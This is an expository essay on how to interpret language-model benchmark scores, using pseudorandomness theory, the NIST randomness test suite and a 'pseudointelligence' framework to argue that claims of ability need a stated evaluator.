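# Pseudorandomness as a Model for Evaluating Language Models, and the Case Against Fixed Benchmark Suites

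## What a benchmark score is taken to show

A language model is a computer program that produces text. Its makers train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the next word well. Training doesn't show them what the finished program can do, so researchers test it, usually with a benchmark, which is a set of questions with known answers, scored as a percentage. *Pseudointelligence* (Murty, Paradise and Sharma, 2023) argues that fixed benchmarks cannot measure progress, and that a claim of ability is meaningful only relative to a stated evaluator, the person or procedure that asks the questions. The argument draws on pseudorandomness, the part of computer science that studies imitations of chance that pass for the real thing.

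### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark's questions are called items. The answer key gives the right response to each item, a scoring rule determines whether the model's response counts as a match, and the score is the average over all items. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that about four in five relied at least partly on exact matching, which gives credit only when a response agrees with the key. The paper uses a separate term, "phenomenon", for what the items and scoring are meant to measure.

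GSM8K, a widely used example, contains about 8,500 school mathematics problems written by people, with 1,000 set aside for testing. OpenAI released it in 2021 with the paper *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021). Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week and shares them equally among 16 people, and the model has to work out how many each person gets. Only the final answer, 6, counts, so a model that sets the problem up correctly but gets the last division wrong receives no credit.

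Benchmarks of this sort began as a way to limit what researchers claimed. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) recounts that the US defence research agency DARPA adopted the method in the late 1980s, after researchers had promised machine translation and machine vision within a few years and fallen far short of both. Researchers worked on a narrow, well-defined problem with public data, and DARPA judged their programs on data that nobody had used to build them. Freiesleben and Zezulka find it ironic that researchers now use the same method to support claims of general capability.

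### From 920 right answers to an ability

Suppose a model correctly answers 920 of 1,000 published arithmetic word problems. People commonly make three increasingly strong claims about such a model: that it got 92% of these problems right; that it would get about 92% of such problems right, including ones not yet written; and that it is good at mathematical reasoning.

Inferring a model's performance on similar questions from its score on a benchmark is so natural that many reports do not mention the step. In its *New Report* of February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses "benchmark accuracy" for performance on the questions in the benchmark and "generalized accuracy" for performance across the broader universe of similar questions. The difference matters when someone compares models. One model may be clearly ahead of another on the benchmark, but a different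 choice of questions might have reversed the order, so the evidence may not settle which would do better across the broader universe.

Sampling error is the amount by which a score would change if chance had supplied a different set of items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the items as a random draw from an infinite, unseen population of questions and applies the textbook formula. For right-or-wrong items, the standard error is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the score and *n* is the number of items. With *p* = 0.92 and *n* = 1,000, the standard error is 0.0086, and the 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, is roughly 90.3% to 93.7%. If another model scored 93% on a different set of 1,000 problems, that would therefore not be enough to show that it was better. Although this calculation is simple, only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues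 reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

The step from a score to a named ability is different, because no formula covers it. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by Keller, Steed and Bergman of NIST's centre for AI standards, uses this case to illustrate a common mismatch, in which the claim is about mathematical reasoning but the thing measured is accuracy at answering maths problems. Cobbe and colleagues had themselves offered GSM8K as a probe of "informal reasoning ability". The step is understandable because, as Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, users and policymakers do not much care how a system does on any particular mathematics benchmark; they care whether it can do mathematics, because they may want it to file taxes or teach children. But the step requires construct validity,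 the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Bean and colleagues judged GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school maths questions and were more guarded about treating it as a measure of logical reasoning.

### What else has to be true

The interval from 90.3% to 93.7% accounts only for chance in which items were sampled. The conclusion that the model can do problems of this kind also requires that the items were new to the model, that they represent the kind, that they were marked correctly, and that the model did not get its answers by a shortcut.

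The condition that gets the most attention is that the test items be new to the model. Much of a large model's training data, the text it learns from, comes from the internet, where benchmarks are also published. Contamination is the presence of test items, or near copies of them, in that data. A contaminated model may be recalling an answer when it seems to be working one out. How much this inflates scores varies a good deal. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) reports that some models of the day scored up to 8% lower on 1,205 new problems, commissioned to match GSM8K, than on GSM8K itself, while the strongest models' scores hardly dropped.

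Those new problems were still a fixed list, given to every model. A tester can instead write a rule that generates problems. For example, if Beth bakes *b* batches of *d* dozen cookies and shares them equally among *n* people, each person gets 12*bd*/*n* cookies, and the tester can choose new values each time (with *n* dividing the total). Such a rule can produce a new problem for every model, but Zhang and colleagues point out that varying the numbers in a problem reaches only a tiny part of the space of possible problems.

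How well a thousand items represent their kind depends on how they were chosen. Bean and colleagues give the example of a competition that forbids calculators. Its setters pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so success there is poor evidence of success on the same problems with large or awkward numbers. Over a quarter of the benchmarks in their review include at least some items chosen because they were readily available. Cobbe and colleagues tried to do better by avoiding problems that shared a template or differed only in surface detail, which are the kind of problems that a rule like the one for Beth's cookies generates.

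Freiesleben and Zezulka describe an attempt to rebuild ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, using the original procedure. Models did 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, though their order stayed the same. The researchers who rebuilt it attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the two sets were assembled, rather than to years of tuning models to the old one. If they are right, a score can fail to carry over to seemingly similar items even when nobody has cheated and no model has seen the test.

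Marking errors are surprisingly common for school arithmetic. One GSM8K problem has no right answer because it begins with ten stalls of cows and later refers to "the twenty stalls". Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of their problems were broken, but Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, rechecked a sample and found errors in at least 5%. If 50 of the thousand problems in the invented case were faulty, they could account for more than half of the model's 80 misses. That alone would not justify raising the 92% score, because Vendrow and colleagues also found real failures on easy questions among the faulty ones.

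Shortcuts are the hardest of these to detect from outside. A program that combined the numbers in a word problem in the order they appeared, ignoring the story, would get some problems right. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a second model to judge solutions, they labelled each solution by its final answer alone, and noted that some solutions reach the correct number through flawed reasoning. Exact matching on a benchmark also misses flawed reasoning when the final answer is correct. Murty and colleagues argue that fixed datasets in general fail to detect when a model has learned simple shortcuts to the right labels.

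### Why the same exam can mean less for a model

Schools infer ability from a few dozen questions, and this usually works. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to people misunderstanding things in a small number of regular ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, rather than five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and one well-chosen question exposes the mistake. An examiner can therefore choose a small set of questions that nobody with any of the usual misunderstandings could answer entirely correctly. Someone who answers them all correctly has none of those misunderstandings, and people rarely have others.

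A language model whose errors differ from human ones could answer every question in the set correctly and still fail on uses of the concept that no person who passed would get wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a score of 95% on a random sample of exam questions predicts about 95% on another sample from the same source. But they argue that predicting performance beyond that source requires assuming that the model makes the kinds of errors people make, and that this assumption needs justification.

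Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, reaches a similar conclusion from the philosophy of induction. Many descriptions fit the same set of right answers. The 920 successes fit a model that can reason about quantities, and also one that can handle short, tidy English problems with small whole numbers and no irrelevant details. These descriptions imply different results on a muddled question from a real shopkeeper. Another thousand items of the same kind would shrink the sampling error but might not help decide between the descriptions. Reynolds adds that a chain of inferences can fail even when each inference is sound. One study may show that a model does well on new word problems, and another that accountants catch most errors in its drafts, without either study starting from the other's result.

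### Two uses of the analogy with pseudorandomness

A source of bits is pseudorandom if no test in a stated class can distinguish its output from fair coin flips by more than a small margin. This idea can be applied to testing language models in two different ways, which are easy to confuse.

In one, the model plays the part of the imitation, and the real capability, which Murty and colleagues treat as a source of acceptable answers to each question, takes the place of the coin flips. An evaluator asks questions and tries to tell which of the two is replying. Evaluators should then report whether an evaluator of a stated kind can tell them apart. A percentage score on a list of questions is at most one crude way of trying to do this. The 2023 paper proposes this approach under the maxim that "(perceived) intelligence lies in the eye of the beholder". It was published that December in the *Findings*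 volume of EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing.

In the other, the randomness is in the test itself. A tester writes a program that turns a seed, a random number, into a test item with a checkable answer, and draws new seeds for each test. The model's answers are then marked right or wrong as usual. The 2023 paper does not propose this. Its "seed samples" are starting examples from which an evaluator builds a harder test, not random numbers.

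An evaluator could try to tell a model from the real capability without drawing items from random seeds, for example by using handwritten questions. A tester could also draw items from seeds and report only a score, such as 92%. The strength of the evaluator connects the two approaches. In the paper's scheme, a fixed dataset is also an evaluator. It picks one of its stored examples at random and accepts the model if the reply matches the stored answer. Once the examples are public, a model can pass by memorizing them, and drawing new items from random seeds is one way to prevent this.

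## Pseudorandomness, and why a fixed battery of tests cannot certify it

Murty and colleagues introduce pseudorandomness with a coin toss. Tessa tosses a coin and Obi calls it to decide who goes first in a game. If Obi has only eyesight to go on, the toss is fair. The same toss is unfair if Obi has sensors that measure how the coin left Tessa's hand and a computer that can work out its flight in a millisecond, because Obi can then easily call it correctly.

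Blum and Micali (1984), in *How to Generate Cryptographically Strong Sequences of Pseudo-Random Bits*, had told a similar story in four stages. A player bets on a coin before it leaves the hand, then while it is spinning, then while it is spinning and the player has a pocket calculator, and finally with a powerful computer that photographs the coin and calculates its speed. From the second stage on, the laws of motion have already fixed the outcome when the player bets. In the second and third stages the player still wins only half the time, because neither a person nor a pocket calculator can solve the equations before the coin lands. With the computer, Blum and Micali suspect, the player might win 51% of the time, which over 10,000 bets comes to about 200 more wins than losses. They conclude that how random an event is depends on the computing resources of whoever is trying to predict it.

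### The definition

The formal definition that Murty and colleagues use compares an imitation with an ideal. Let *X* be a finite set, such as all strings of 16 bits. *U* is the uniform distribution over *X*, which gives every string the same probability, as 16 fair coin flips would. *P* is another distribution over *X*, the imitation. *D* is a class of distinguishers, and each distinguisher *d* is a test that reads a string *x* and either accepts or rejects it. *P* is *ε*-pseudorandom against *D* if, for every *d* in *D*,

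| Pr[*d*(*x*) accepts, with *x* drawn from *P*] − Pr[*d*(*x*) accepts, with *x* drawn from *U*] | < *ε*.

Pr stands for probability, and *ε* (epsilon) is a number between 0 and 1, usually small. The definition is met when every test in the class accepts the imitation and the real thing at rates that differ by less than *ε*. That difference is the test's advantage. The vertical bars discard its sign, so it doesn't matter whether "accept" means "looks random" or "looks fake".

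The definition applies to every test in the class, so a single test with an advantage of *ε* or more refutes the claim, however many other tests the imitation passes. Someone who calls a source pseudorandom without naming *D* and *ε* has not made a definite claim.

### Fifteen coin flips and a sixteenth bit

A small example shows how much the class of tests matters. Suppose we flip a fair coin 15 times, writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and then add a sixteenth bit that makes the total number of ones even. The last bit is 0 if the flips gave eight ones, for example, and 1 if they gave nine. This bit is called the parity of the other fifteen. Of the 65,536 strings of 16 bits, this procedure produces only the 32,768 with an even number of ones, each with the same probability.

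If we cover any one of the 16 bits, the visible fifteen can form any of 32,768 patterns, and for each pattern exactly one value of the covered bit makes the count even. Every pattern therefore turns up with probability 1/32,768, just as it would with fair flips. A test that reads at most 15 of the bits has an advantage of exactly zero, regardless of its complexity or running time. The source is therefore *ε*-pseudorandom against the class of all such tests, for every *ε* above zero.

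A test that reads all 16 bits and accepts when the number of ones is even will always accept this source, but it accepts fair flips only half the time. Its advantage is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, and no test can do better against this source. It takes hardly any computation and needs only one more bit. An even count in a single string is weak evidence, since fair flips give one half the time, but the probability that ten separate strings of fair flips all have even counts is only 1 in 1,024.

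A million different tests that each read 15 bits would all accept this source at exactly the rate at which they accept fair flips, and a second million would add nothing. (If a tester ran two of them on the same string and compared their verdicts, the comparison could succeed, but only because it would be a new test that drew on all 16 bits.)

### From a list of tests to all efficient tests

We can't require a source to pass every possible test, because no sequence does. For any particular sequence, there is a test that accepts everything except that sequence. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how mathematicians ran into this problem when they tried to define what makes a single infinite sequence random. In 1966 Per Martin-Löf got round it by counting only tests that a computer program could carry out. His definition is workable, but it rules out every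 pseudorandom generator, because no program can print a sequence that meets it.

In the early 1980s, the cryptographers Manuel Blum, Silvio Micali and Andrew Yao therefore narrowed the class again, to tests that run in polynomial time. This means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, which is the usual mathematical stand-in for "feasible". They defined a generator as a program that stretches a short random seed into a much longer string of bits. Blum and Micali required that each bit be quick to compute, and that nobody who had seen the earlier bits, but not the seed, could feasibly predict the next one with better than a 50-50 chance. (Strictly, they allow an edge over 50-50, but as the seed gets longer, the edge must shrink faster than one divided by any polynomial in the seed's length.) Yao instead required that no polynomial-time test could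 distinguish the output from coin flips, and proved the two requirements equivalent.

A predictor gives a test that accepts if the predicted bit matches the actual one. Fair flips pass half the time, and the generator's output passes more often.

Conversely, any test that distinguishes the generator's *n*-bit strings from fair coin flips with advantage *ε* can be turned into a next-bit predictor. Suppose we start with *n* fair flips and replace them with the generator's bits one at a time, from left to right. The test's acceptance rate changes by *ε* in total over the *n* steps, so at least one step changes it by *ε*/*n* or more. The strings before and after that step differ only in whether one bit comes from the generator or from a coin. To predict that bit from the ones before it, the predictor guesses the bit at random, fills in the rest of the string with coin flips, runs the test, and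 keeps or reverses its guess depending on the result. It is right with probability at least 1/2 + *ε*/*n*. With the parity source, the first 15 replacements change nothing and the sixteenth raises the acceptance rate from 1/2 to 1, so the predictor gets the last bit right every time.

Because of this equivalence, a generator whose output no efficient method can predict also passes every other efficient test, including tests nobody has thought of. It is also safe to use in ordinary programs. Finzi and colleagues give the example of quicksort, a sorting method that makes random choices. If quicksort ran noticeably longer on a generator's bits than on truly random ones, timing it would be an efficient test that the generator fails, and a good generator passes all efficient tests.

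Nobody can establish such a claim by running tests, because there are infinitely many possible tests. Blum and Micali instead built a generator and proved that any efficient method of predicting its next bit would yield an efficient method of solving the discrete logarithm problem. That problem is to find a secret exponent *x*, given a number *g*, a large prime, and the remainder when *g* raised to the power *x* is divided by that prime. Computing the remainder from *x* is fast, but Blum and Micali knew of no fast way to recover *x* from the remainder.

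Their result that the generator is good assumes that discrete logarithms are hard to compute, which nobody has proved. A function is one-way if it is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Standard constructions turn one-way functions into pseudorandom generators and vice versa, so one exists if and only if the other does. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira note in their October 2026 survey, *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, that it is still unknown whether hard problems can support secure cryptography. Some weaker classes of tests can be fooled without any unproven assumption. This was true of the parity example, and according to the primer *Pseudorandom Generators*, it is also true of tests with limited memory.

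### Fifteen tests in a government publication

People were checking random digits against lists of tests before this theory existed. Saarinen (2022), in *SP 800-22 and GM/T 0005-2012 Tests*, traces the practice to the late 1930s, when the statisticians Kendall and Babington Smith proposed four tests. NIST published a much longer list in October 2000 as Special Publication 800-22. The 2010 edition, *A Statistical Test Suite for Random and Pseudorandom Number Generators* (Rukhin, Soto and colleagues, 2010), contains 15 tests.

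A tester typically gives the suite a million bits. Each test computes a quantity from them and compares it with what fair coin flips would give. The simplest test counts the ones. In a million fair flips, that count has a standard deviation of 500, so a test at the 1% level rejects a sequence whose count is more than about 1,288 away from 500,000. The sequence 010101… has exactly 500,000 ones, but it fails a test that looks at runs of identical bits. Other tests look for periodic patterns, or for a simple circuit that could reproduce the sequence.

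At the 1% significance level, a fair coin fails any given test about once in a hundred attempts. The opposite error, accepting a bad generator, has no single rate because, as Rukhin and colleagues explain, a sequence can be non-random in infinitely many ways, and a test's chance of missing the problem differs for each. For the same reason, they consider no finite set of tests "complete", and they warn in their abstract that statistical testing "cannot serve as a substitute for cryptanalysis", the study of how to break a system.

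Saarinen complains that people still presented results from statistical test suites as the only evidence that a generator was fit for cryptography, and cites a 2020 paper that used such results to support making random numbers by DNA synthesis.

Saarinen found counterexamples in the suite's own appendix, which describes nine generators. Saarinen judges none of them suitable for modern cryptography, though many pass the tests. One starts with a 512-bit number, cubes it, keeps the lowest 512 bits as its next block of output, and repeats. Saarinen shows that the last byte (eight bits) of each block recurs every 16 blocks. A test could therefore compare the last bytes of two blocks 16 places apart. These bytes always match in the generator's output but match only once in 256 times in fair flips, so reading two bytes gives an advantage of 255/256. According to Saarinen, the suite's 15 tests do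 not detect the repetition.

Standard cryptographic algorithms also pass the suite, even when they run with no secret seed. Anyone who knows the algorithm and its starting value can then reproduce every bit. Saarinen expects good physical sources, such as noise in a circuit, to fail because their raw output, though unpredictable, is usually not uniform. Passing is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a source to be safe.

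Another generator in the appendix, Blum-Blum-Shub, does have a conditional proof like Blum and Micali's. It repeatedly squares a number and keeps the remainder after dividing by the product of two large primes. Saarinen objects that someone who fixed the primes in advance and kept a record of them may be able to recover the generator's secrets, and that anyone with a large quantum computer could find the primes. Either person would be in Obi's position with the sensors.

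### From testing the output to examining the design

NIST opened a review of the suite in August 2021. In January 2022, its *Announcement of Proposal to Revise Special Publication 800-22 Revision 1a* (NIST, 2022) proposed to "clarify the use" of the tests and make technical corrections. Saarinen wrote the paper as a comment on this proposal and asked NIST to withdraw the publication. On 19 April, NIST (2022) decided to keep and revise it, but took a firmer position than before, saying the revision would reject the use of the suite for assessing cryptographic random number generators. Three years later, Riesinger and Fuß (2025), in *Testing the Tests*, found wrong example calculations, imprecise constants and bugs in the accompanying code, and offered their list as input to the revision, which was still under way.

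By the time of the decision, NIST no longer relied on the suite to approve cryptographic products. It used the SP 800-90 series to examine two parts of a generator separately, the program that stretches a seed and the physical source that supplies the seed's unpredictability, or entropy.

The series specifies designs for the program that are built on well-studied cryptographic algorithms. Saarinen describes the aim as proving that anyone who broke the generator would also have broken the algorithm inside it, the form of argument Blum and Micali used. Testers then check that a product implements the design correctly by giving it chosen inputs and comparing its outputs with known answers. A fixed set of tests works reasonably well here because the design determines every correct output.

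For the physical source, evaluators review the design and examine the raw noise, since processing can make poor noise look random. They may also ask for a stochastic model, a mathematical description of how the device produces its noise, and use it to estimate how unpredictable the output should be. Germany's evaluation scheme commonly requires such a model, while NIST's only suggests one. Statistical tests are then used only to check whether the device behaves as its model predicts. The last document in the series, NIST's *Recommendation for Random Bit Generator Constructions* (2025), covers how to combine the program and the source.

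Examining the design can fail too. For some years the SP 800-90 series itself included the generator Dual_EC_DRBG. Saarinen explains that it had a backdoor, because whoever chose its public constants could hold a private key that revealed its internal state. NIST removed it in 2014.

### How far the lesson carries over to benchmarks

Like the NIST suite, a fixed benchmark is a finite list of checks, and passing it rules out only the failures those checks can detect. Adding tidy word problems may not expose a model that fails on muddled ones, just as adding 15-bit tests never exposes the parity source.

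Fixed lists can still be useful. A generator that badly fails the count-of-ones test is almost certainly defective, and Rukhin and colleagues recommended their suite only as a possible first step. NIST's decision also concerns cryptography, where an opponent may be searching for a weakness the tests missed. Someone who wants to know how a model will do on next month's routine arithmetic has no such opponent and can accept weaker evidence.

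To support the stronger claims, though, cryptographers can read a generator's design and sometimes prove, given an assumption, that no efficient test will succeed. People who test language models cannot do the same. A model's abilities come from training, and there is no comparable proof that a model's failure at arithmetic would let someone solve a famously hard problem. The evaluators that Murty and colleagues define have only black-box access, meaning that they can question the model and see its replies but cannot look inside it. Saarinen thinks such access is inadequate for judging a generator. It can still support a claim that particular evaluators failed to tell a model from the real capability, and the definition of pseudointelligence makes that kind of claim precise.

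The analogy is weakest where it requires an ideal to compare the model with. Everyone agrees that 16 fair coin flips produce each possible string with probability 1/65,536. A tester can therefore calculate, before seeing any data, that the parity test should accept half the time and the two-byte comparison once in 256. Rukhin and colleagues use the word "benchmark" for this imaginary perfect coin, not for their list of tests. Murty and colleagues acknowledge that intelligence, unlike randomness, has no canonical mathematical form, so anyone who applies their framework has to choose a capability and define it.

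How much this matters depends on the task. The problem about Beth sharing her cookies has an indisputable answer, but someone still has to decide how large the numbers may get, how often to include irrelevant details, and whether badly worded questions count as part of the capability. When a model advises a shopkeeper or summarizes a report, people may also disagree about which replies are acceptable. Unlike the maker of a generator that fails to imitate fair coin flips, a developer whose model fails such a test can argue that the tester chose the wrong ideal.

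## Pseudointelligence, or capability as judged by a stated evaluator

Murty and colleagues define what a claim of ability means once someone has chosen a capability and an evaluator. They don't try to settle which ideal is right. Their first definition applies to a single finished model, and their second to a training method.

### Models, capabilities and evaluators

Let *X* be a set of questions and *Y* a set of replies. A model *g* takes a question from *X* and returns a reply from *Y*, which may vary when the question is repeated. A capability, written *μ*, is a probability distribution over pairs of a question and an acceptable reply. It sets how often each question comes up and, for each question, how likely each acceptable reply is. For "name a prime number below ten", the acceptable replies are 2, 3, 5 and 7, and *μ* might give each a probability of 1/4. Most arithmetic questions have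 only one acceptable reply, which has probability 1.

Anyone can therefore query a capability as if it were another model. Given a question *x*, it returns an acceptable answer drawn with the right probabilities.

The evaluator *e* asks *r* questions one at a time, then accepts if it judges that the replies came from the real capability and rejects otherwise. Each question may depend on earlier replies, so an evaluator that gets an odd answer about haiku can ask a follow-up question. Murty and colleagues prefer the word "evaluator" to "benchmark" because it suggests an active participant rather than a passive dataset.

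### The distinction between a model and a capability

Definition 3.1 in the paper is a test's advantage, with the model as the imitation and the capability as the ideal:

dist(*g*, *μ*) = | Pr[*e* accepts *g*] − Pr[*e* accepts *μ*] |.

This number is the distinction, and it is always relative to a particular evaluator *e*. If it is greater than *ε*, *e* can *ε*-distinguish the model from the capability.

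The fixed dataset can be treated as an evaluator that asks one of its stored questions and accepts only the stored answer. When every question has a single acceptable reply, the real capability always passes, and the model passes at a rate equal to its benchmark score. The distinction is then the model's error rate, which is 0.08 for the model that got 920 of 1,000 word problems right.

Suppose the evaluator instead draws 20 of the stored problems and accepts only if all the answers are right. The same model now passes with probability 0.92 to the power 20, or about 0.19, and the distinction is 0.81. Both distinctions are correct, but they apply to different evaluators, so neither is much use to a reader who doesn't know which evaluator produced it.

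Exact matching works less well when a question has several acceptable answers. If the stored answer to the question about primes is 7, the real capability gives a different answer three times in four and fails, while a model that has memorized 7 passes every time. The distinction is 0.75, but in the imitation's favor.

### Ten thousand sums

Suppose the capability is adding two whole numbers from 0 to 99. There are 10,000 equally likely questions (counting 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 separately), each with one right answer. The model only memorizes. It receives 20,000 random examples, stores each with its answer in a lookup table, and leaves the answer blank for any question that isn't in the table.

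A single random draw misses a given sum with probability 0.9999, so all 20,000 draws miss it with probability 0.9999 to the power 20,000, or about 0.135. The lookup table therefore covers about 86.5% of the sums and is missing roughly 1,350.

Suppose a tester uses a fixed list of sums, all of which have leaked into the 20,000 examples. The lookup table then has an entry for every question on the list, so it passes however long the list is. A tester who draws fresh questions at random from all 10,000 gets a different result.

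| Evaluator | Accepts real addition | Accepts the lookup table | Distinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question from the leaked list | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One fresh question | 1 | 0.865 | 0.135 |
| Twenty fresh questions, all of which must be right | 1 | 0.055 | 0.945 |

The model is the same in all three rows. Either a person or a program could supply the fresh questions, as long as nobody chose them from the leaked list.

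### Definition 3.2 and its two learners

Murty and colleagues regard intelligence as the ability to learn capabilities, which is more than having one of them. Their second definition therefore concerns a model learner, a procedure that takes *m* samples from *μ* and produces a model *g*. An evaluator learner takes *n* other samples from the same *μ* and produces an evaluator *e* aimed at that capability. The model learner is pseudointelligent with respect to the evaluator learner and a class of capabilities if, for every *μ* in the class and every *ε* and *δ* between 0 and 1,

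Pr[dist(*g*, *μ*) ≤ *ε*] ≥ 1 − *δ*.

The probability is taken over the samples and any random choices in the two procedures. The error term *ε* limits how well the evaluator may distinguish a given model from the capability, and *δ* (delta) limits how often the whole process may exceed that limit. With *ε* = 0.05 and *δ* = 0.01, researchers who trained a new model and a new evaluator many times should find a distinction above 0.05 in no more than about one run in a hundred. The sample sizes *m* and *n* and the number of questions *r* may grow as *ε* and *δ* shrink.

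The two learners have to draw their samples independently. The leaked list fails this requirement because the model and the tester had the same samples, so a perfect score on it does not support a claim of pseudointelligence.

The definition does not rule out lookup tables, though. With about 138,000 examples, there is a 99% chance that the table has an entry for every sum, and if it does, no evaluator can tell it from real addition. The size of *m* is suspicious, since a child who has grasped column addition needs far fewer examples. The method is also impractical for numbers up to 999,999, which have a trillion possible sums. So a claim of pseudointelligence that leaves out *m* or the range of questions omits much of what people want to know when they ask whether something has learned to add.

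### Two principles and four resources

The paper's first principle is that a claim of intelligence must come with an explicitly defined evaluator and capabilities. For example, "The model can add" might be replaced with a claim that someone else can check: "an evaluator that asks 20 random sums of numbers below 100, and requires every answer to be right, has a distinction of at most 0.05".

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes a similar approach and adds the model to what an evaluation should specify. Its "identity conditions" record which version of a model the evaluators tested. When the paper applies them to one earlier evaluation, it lists a size or version for nearly every model, such as the 176-billion-parameter BLOOMZ, but lists ChatGPT only by name.

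The second principle is that developers who put more resources into models should also put more into evaluation. (A third concerns models that evaluate themselves.) The lookup table shows why. Tripling its examples from 20,000 to 60,000 leaves only about 25 gaps, and the distinction for the evaluator with 20 fresh questions falls from 0.945 to 0.048. To get back to 0.945, the evaluator would need about 1,170 questions, nearly 60 times as many. That large an increase is specific to this learner, whose gaps shrink exponentially as it gets more examples, but an evaluator that is adequate for one model can clearly be useless for the next.

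Murty and colleagues compare four kinds of resource on the two sides:

- **Samples.** How many examples of the capability does each learner receive, and how fast do *m* and *n* grow as the error terms shrink?
- **Expressivity.** How many different models, and how many different evaluators, could the learners produce? A crude measure is the number of bits it takes to specify one of them. A lookup table with 10,000 entries, each either blank or one of the 199 possible sums, takes about 76,000 bits. A list of 20 questions with their answers takes about 420.
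- **Computing power for learning.** A model that the evaluator can't distinguish may exist without the learner being able to find it.
- **Computing power in use.** How much work does the model do to produce a reply, and how much does the evaluator do to choose its next question and reach a verdict?

Learning theory has more refined measures of expressivity for models, but Murty and colleagues point out that researchers still need to develop them for evaluators. Without such measures, it is hard to tell whether evaluation has kept pace with models.

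The evaluator does not need to match the model in every ability, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) gives the example of factoring a large number into primes. Researchers believe this is infeasible for the hardest large numbers, but a modest program can check a proposed answer by multiplying the factors and testing whether each is prime.

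A more capable evaluator does not necessarily catch more tampering. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers secretly altered or replaced the model they had declared, then gave the outputs to four evaluators of increasing capability. The more capable the evaluator, the more often it accepted the tampered systems. When the researchers replaced a model of 7 billion parameters with one of 1.5 billion, the substitute passed 85.6% of the time under standard marking and 38.3% under stricter marking. The rate fell because the smaller model broke the required output format more often. Otherwise, tampering showed up on the families of questions that tested what had changed.

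These evaluators were judging whether the outputs were good, and a substitute that does the job equally well should pass that test. But the result qualifies the second principle. More resources help if they go into questions whose answers a particular fault would affect, while a more capable judge of the same questions may add little.

### One learned evaluator, or every evaluator in the class

A pseudorandom source must pass every test in the stated class. Definition 3.2 is weaker because it covers only the evaluator that the evaluator learner produces, and the class may contain a much better one that the learner never finds. The lookup table built from 60,000 examples is within *ε* = 0.05 for the evaluator with 20 random questions, yet it still has about 25 gaps. If 47 + 86 is one of them, an evaluator whose only question is 47 + 86 has a distinction of 1.

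This seemingly serious departure from the analogy has a good reason. An evaluator chooses its questions, whereas a test of randomness reads whatever string the source supplies. If the class contained every evaluator that asks one fixed sum, a model would have to answer all 10,000 sums correctly to pass them all, and a model with a single gap would fail as badly as one with thousands. Such a strict requirement would be little help in judging most useful systems.

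If an imitation had to match its target in every possible context, the match would be impossible to check in general. Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) define such a requirement in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* and conclude that there is no good way to test it, since there can be infinitely many contexts to try. The match becomes measurable when an actual judge generates the questions. In the paper's own tests, the judges are language models.

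So the learned evaluator is best understood as an estimate of what a tester with given resources would find. This is often what we want to know, but the result is much less reassuring when someone has a motive to search for inputs the model gets wrong, such as 47 + 86.

### A way of learning, or a finished model

Definition 3.2 describes what happens when a learner is trained repeatedly, each time on fresh samples. A shopkeeper choosing between two models wants to know about those two models, and outsiders can't rerun a company's training to see how other runs would turn out. Companies also train large models on vast collections of text, which they often disclose little about, rather than on *m* independent samples of one capability.

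The definition also can't simply treat finished models as a special case. It requires that, for every *ε*, the learner come within *ε* of the capability when it has enough samples. A finished model that gets 1% of sums wrong will never come within 0.001 of the capability, at least for an evaluator that draws random sums and checks them.

Definition 3.1 with a stated *ε* is enough for claims about finished models. The distinctions in the addition example all concern such models, and none depends on how the lookup table was made, except that someone had to know which questions had leaked. The second definition is useful when the claim is about learning. For example, to test whether a model can learn an unfamiliar notation from a few worked examples in its prompt, researchers could treat those examples as the *m* samples, supply new ones each time, and measure how often the prompted model satisfies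 an evaluator trained on different examples.

### Models that are better than the reference

Definition 3.1 takes the absolute value of the difference, so an evaluator can distinguish a model from the capability because the model is better. Suppose a tester takes *μ* from the work of clerks who get 2% of sums wrong. An evaluator that poses 50 sums and accepts only if it finds a mistake will accept the clerks about 64% of the time. It will never accept a model that adds perfectly, so the distinction is about 0.64.

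Correcting the clerks' mistakes solves only part of the problem. The tester did choose the wrong *μ*, since Murty and colleagues define a capability by its acceptable replies, and wrong sums are not acceptable. But an evaluator can still reject a model that makes no mistakes. Suppose a model always names 7 when asked for a prime below ten. An evaluator can ask the question twice and accept only if the two replies differ. It then accepts the real capability three times in four and never accepts the model.

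Removing the absolute value and counting only cases where the evaluator accepts the capability more often isn't enough, because every evaluator has an opposite that accepts whenever the first rejects, which flips the sign of the difference. (Cao and Vempala use this swap to treat every advantage as positive.) The evaluators have to accept replies for being correct.

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), which Paradise wrote with Amit, Goldwasser and one other researcher, has a cleaner setup. Its general version replaces the single right answer with a relation that specifies which replies are correct for each question, without assigning them probabilities. A question can have several correct replies, or none. Under this definition, the model that always answers 7 is correct. A tester who cares about variety, for example in a program that writes test questions, can keep the distribution.

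An evaluator that marks only correctness will miss improvements as well as harmless differences. In one substitution in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, the replacement scored higher than the declared model and passed standard marking every time.

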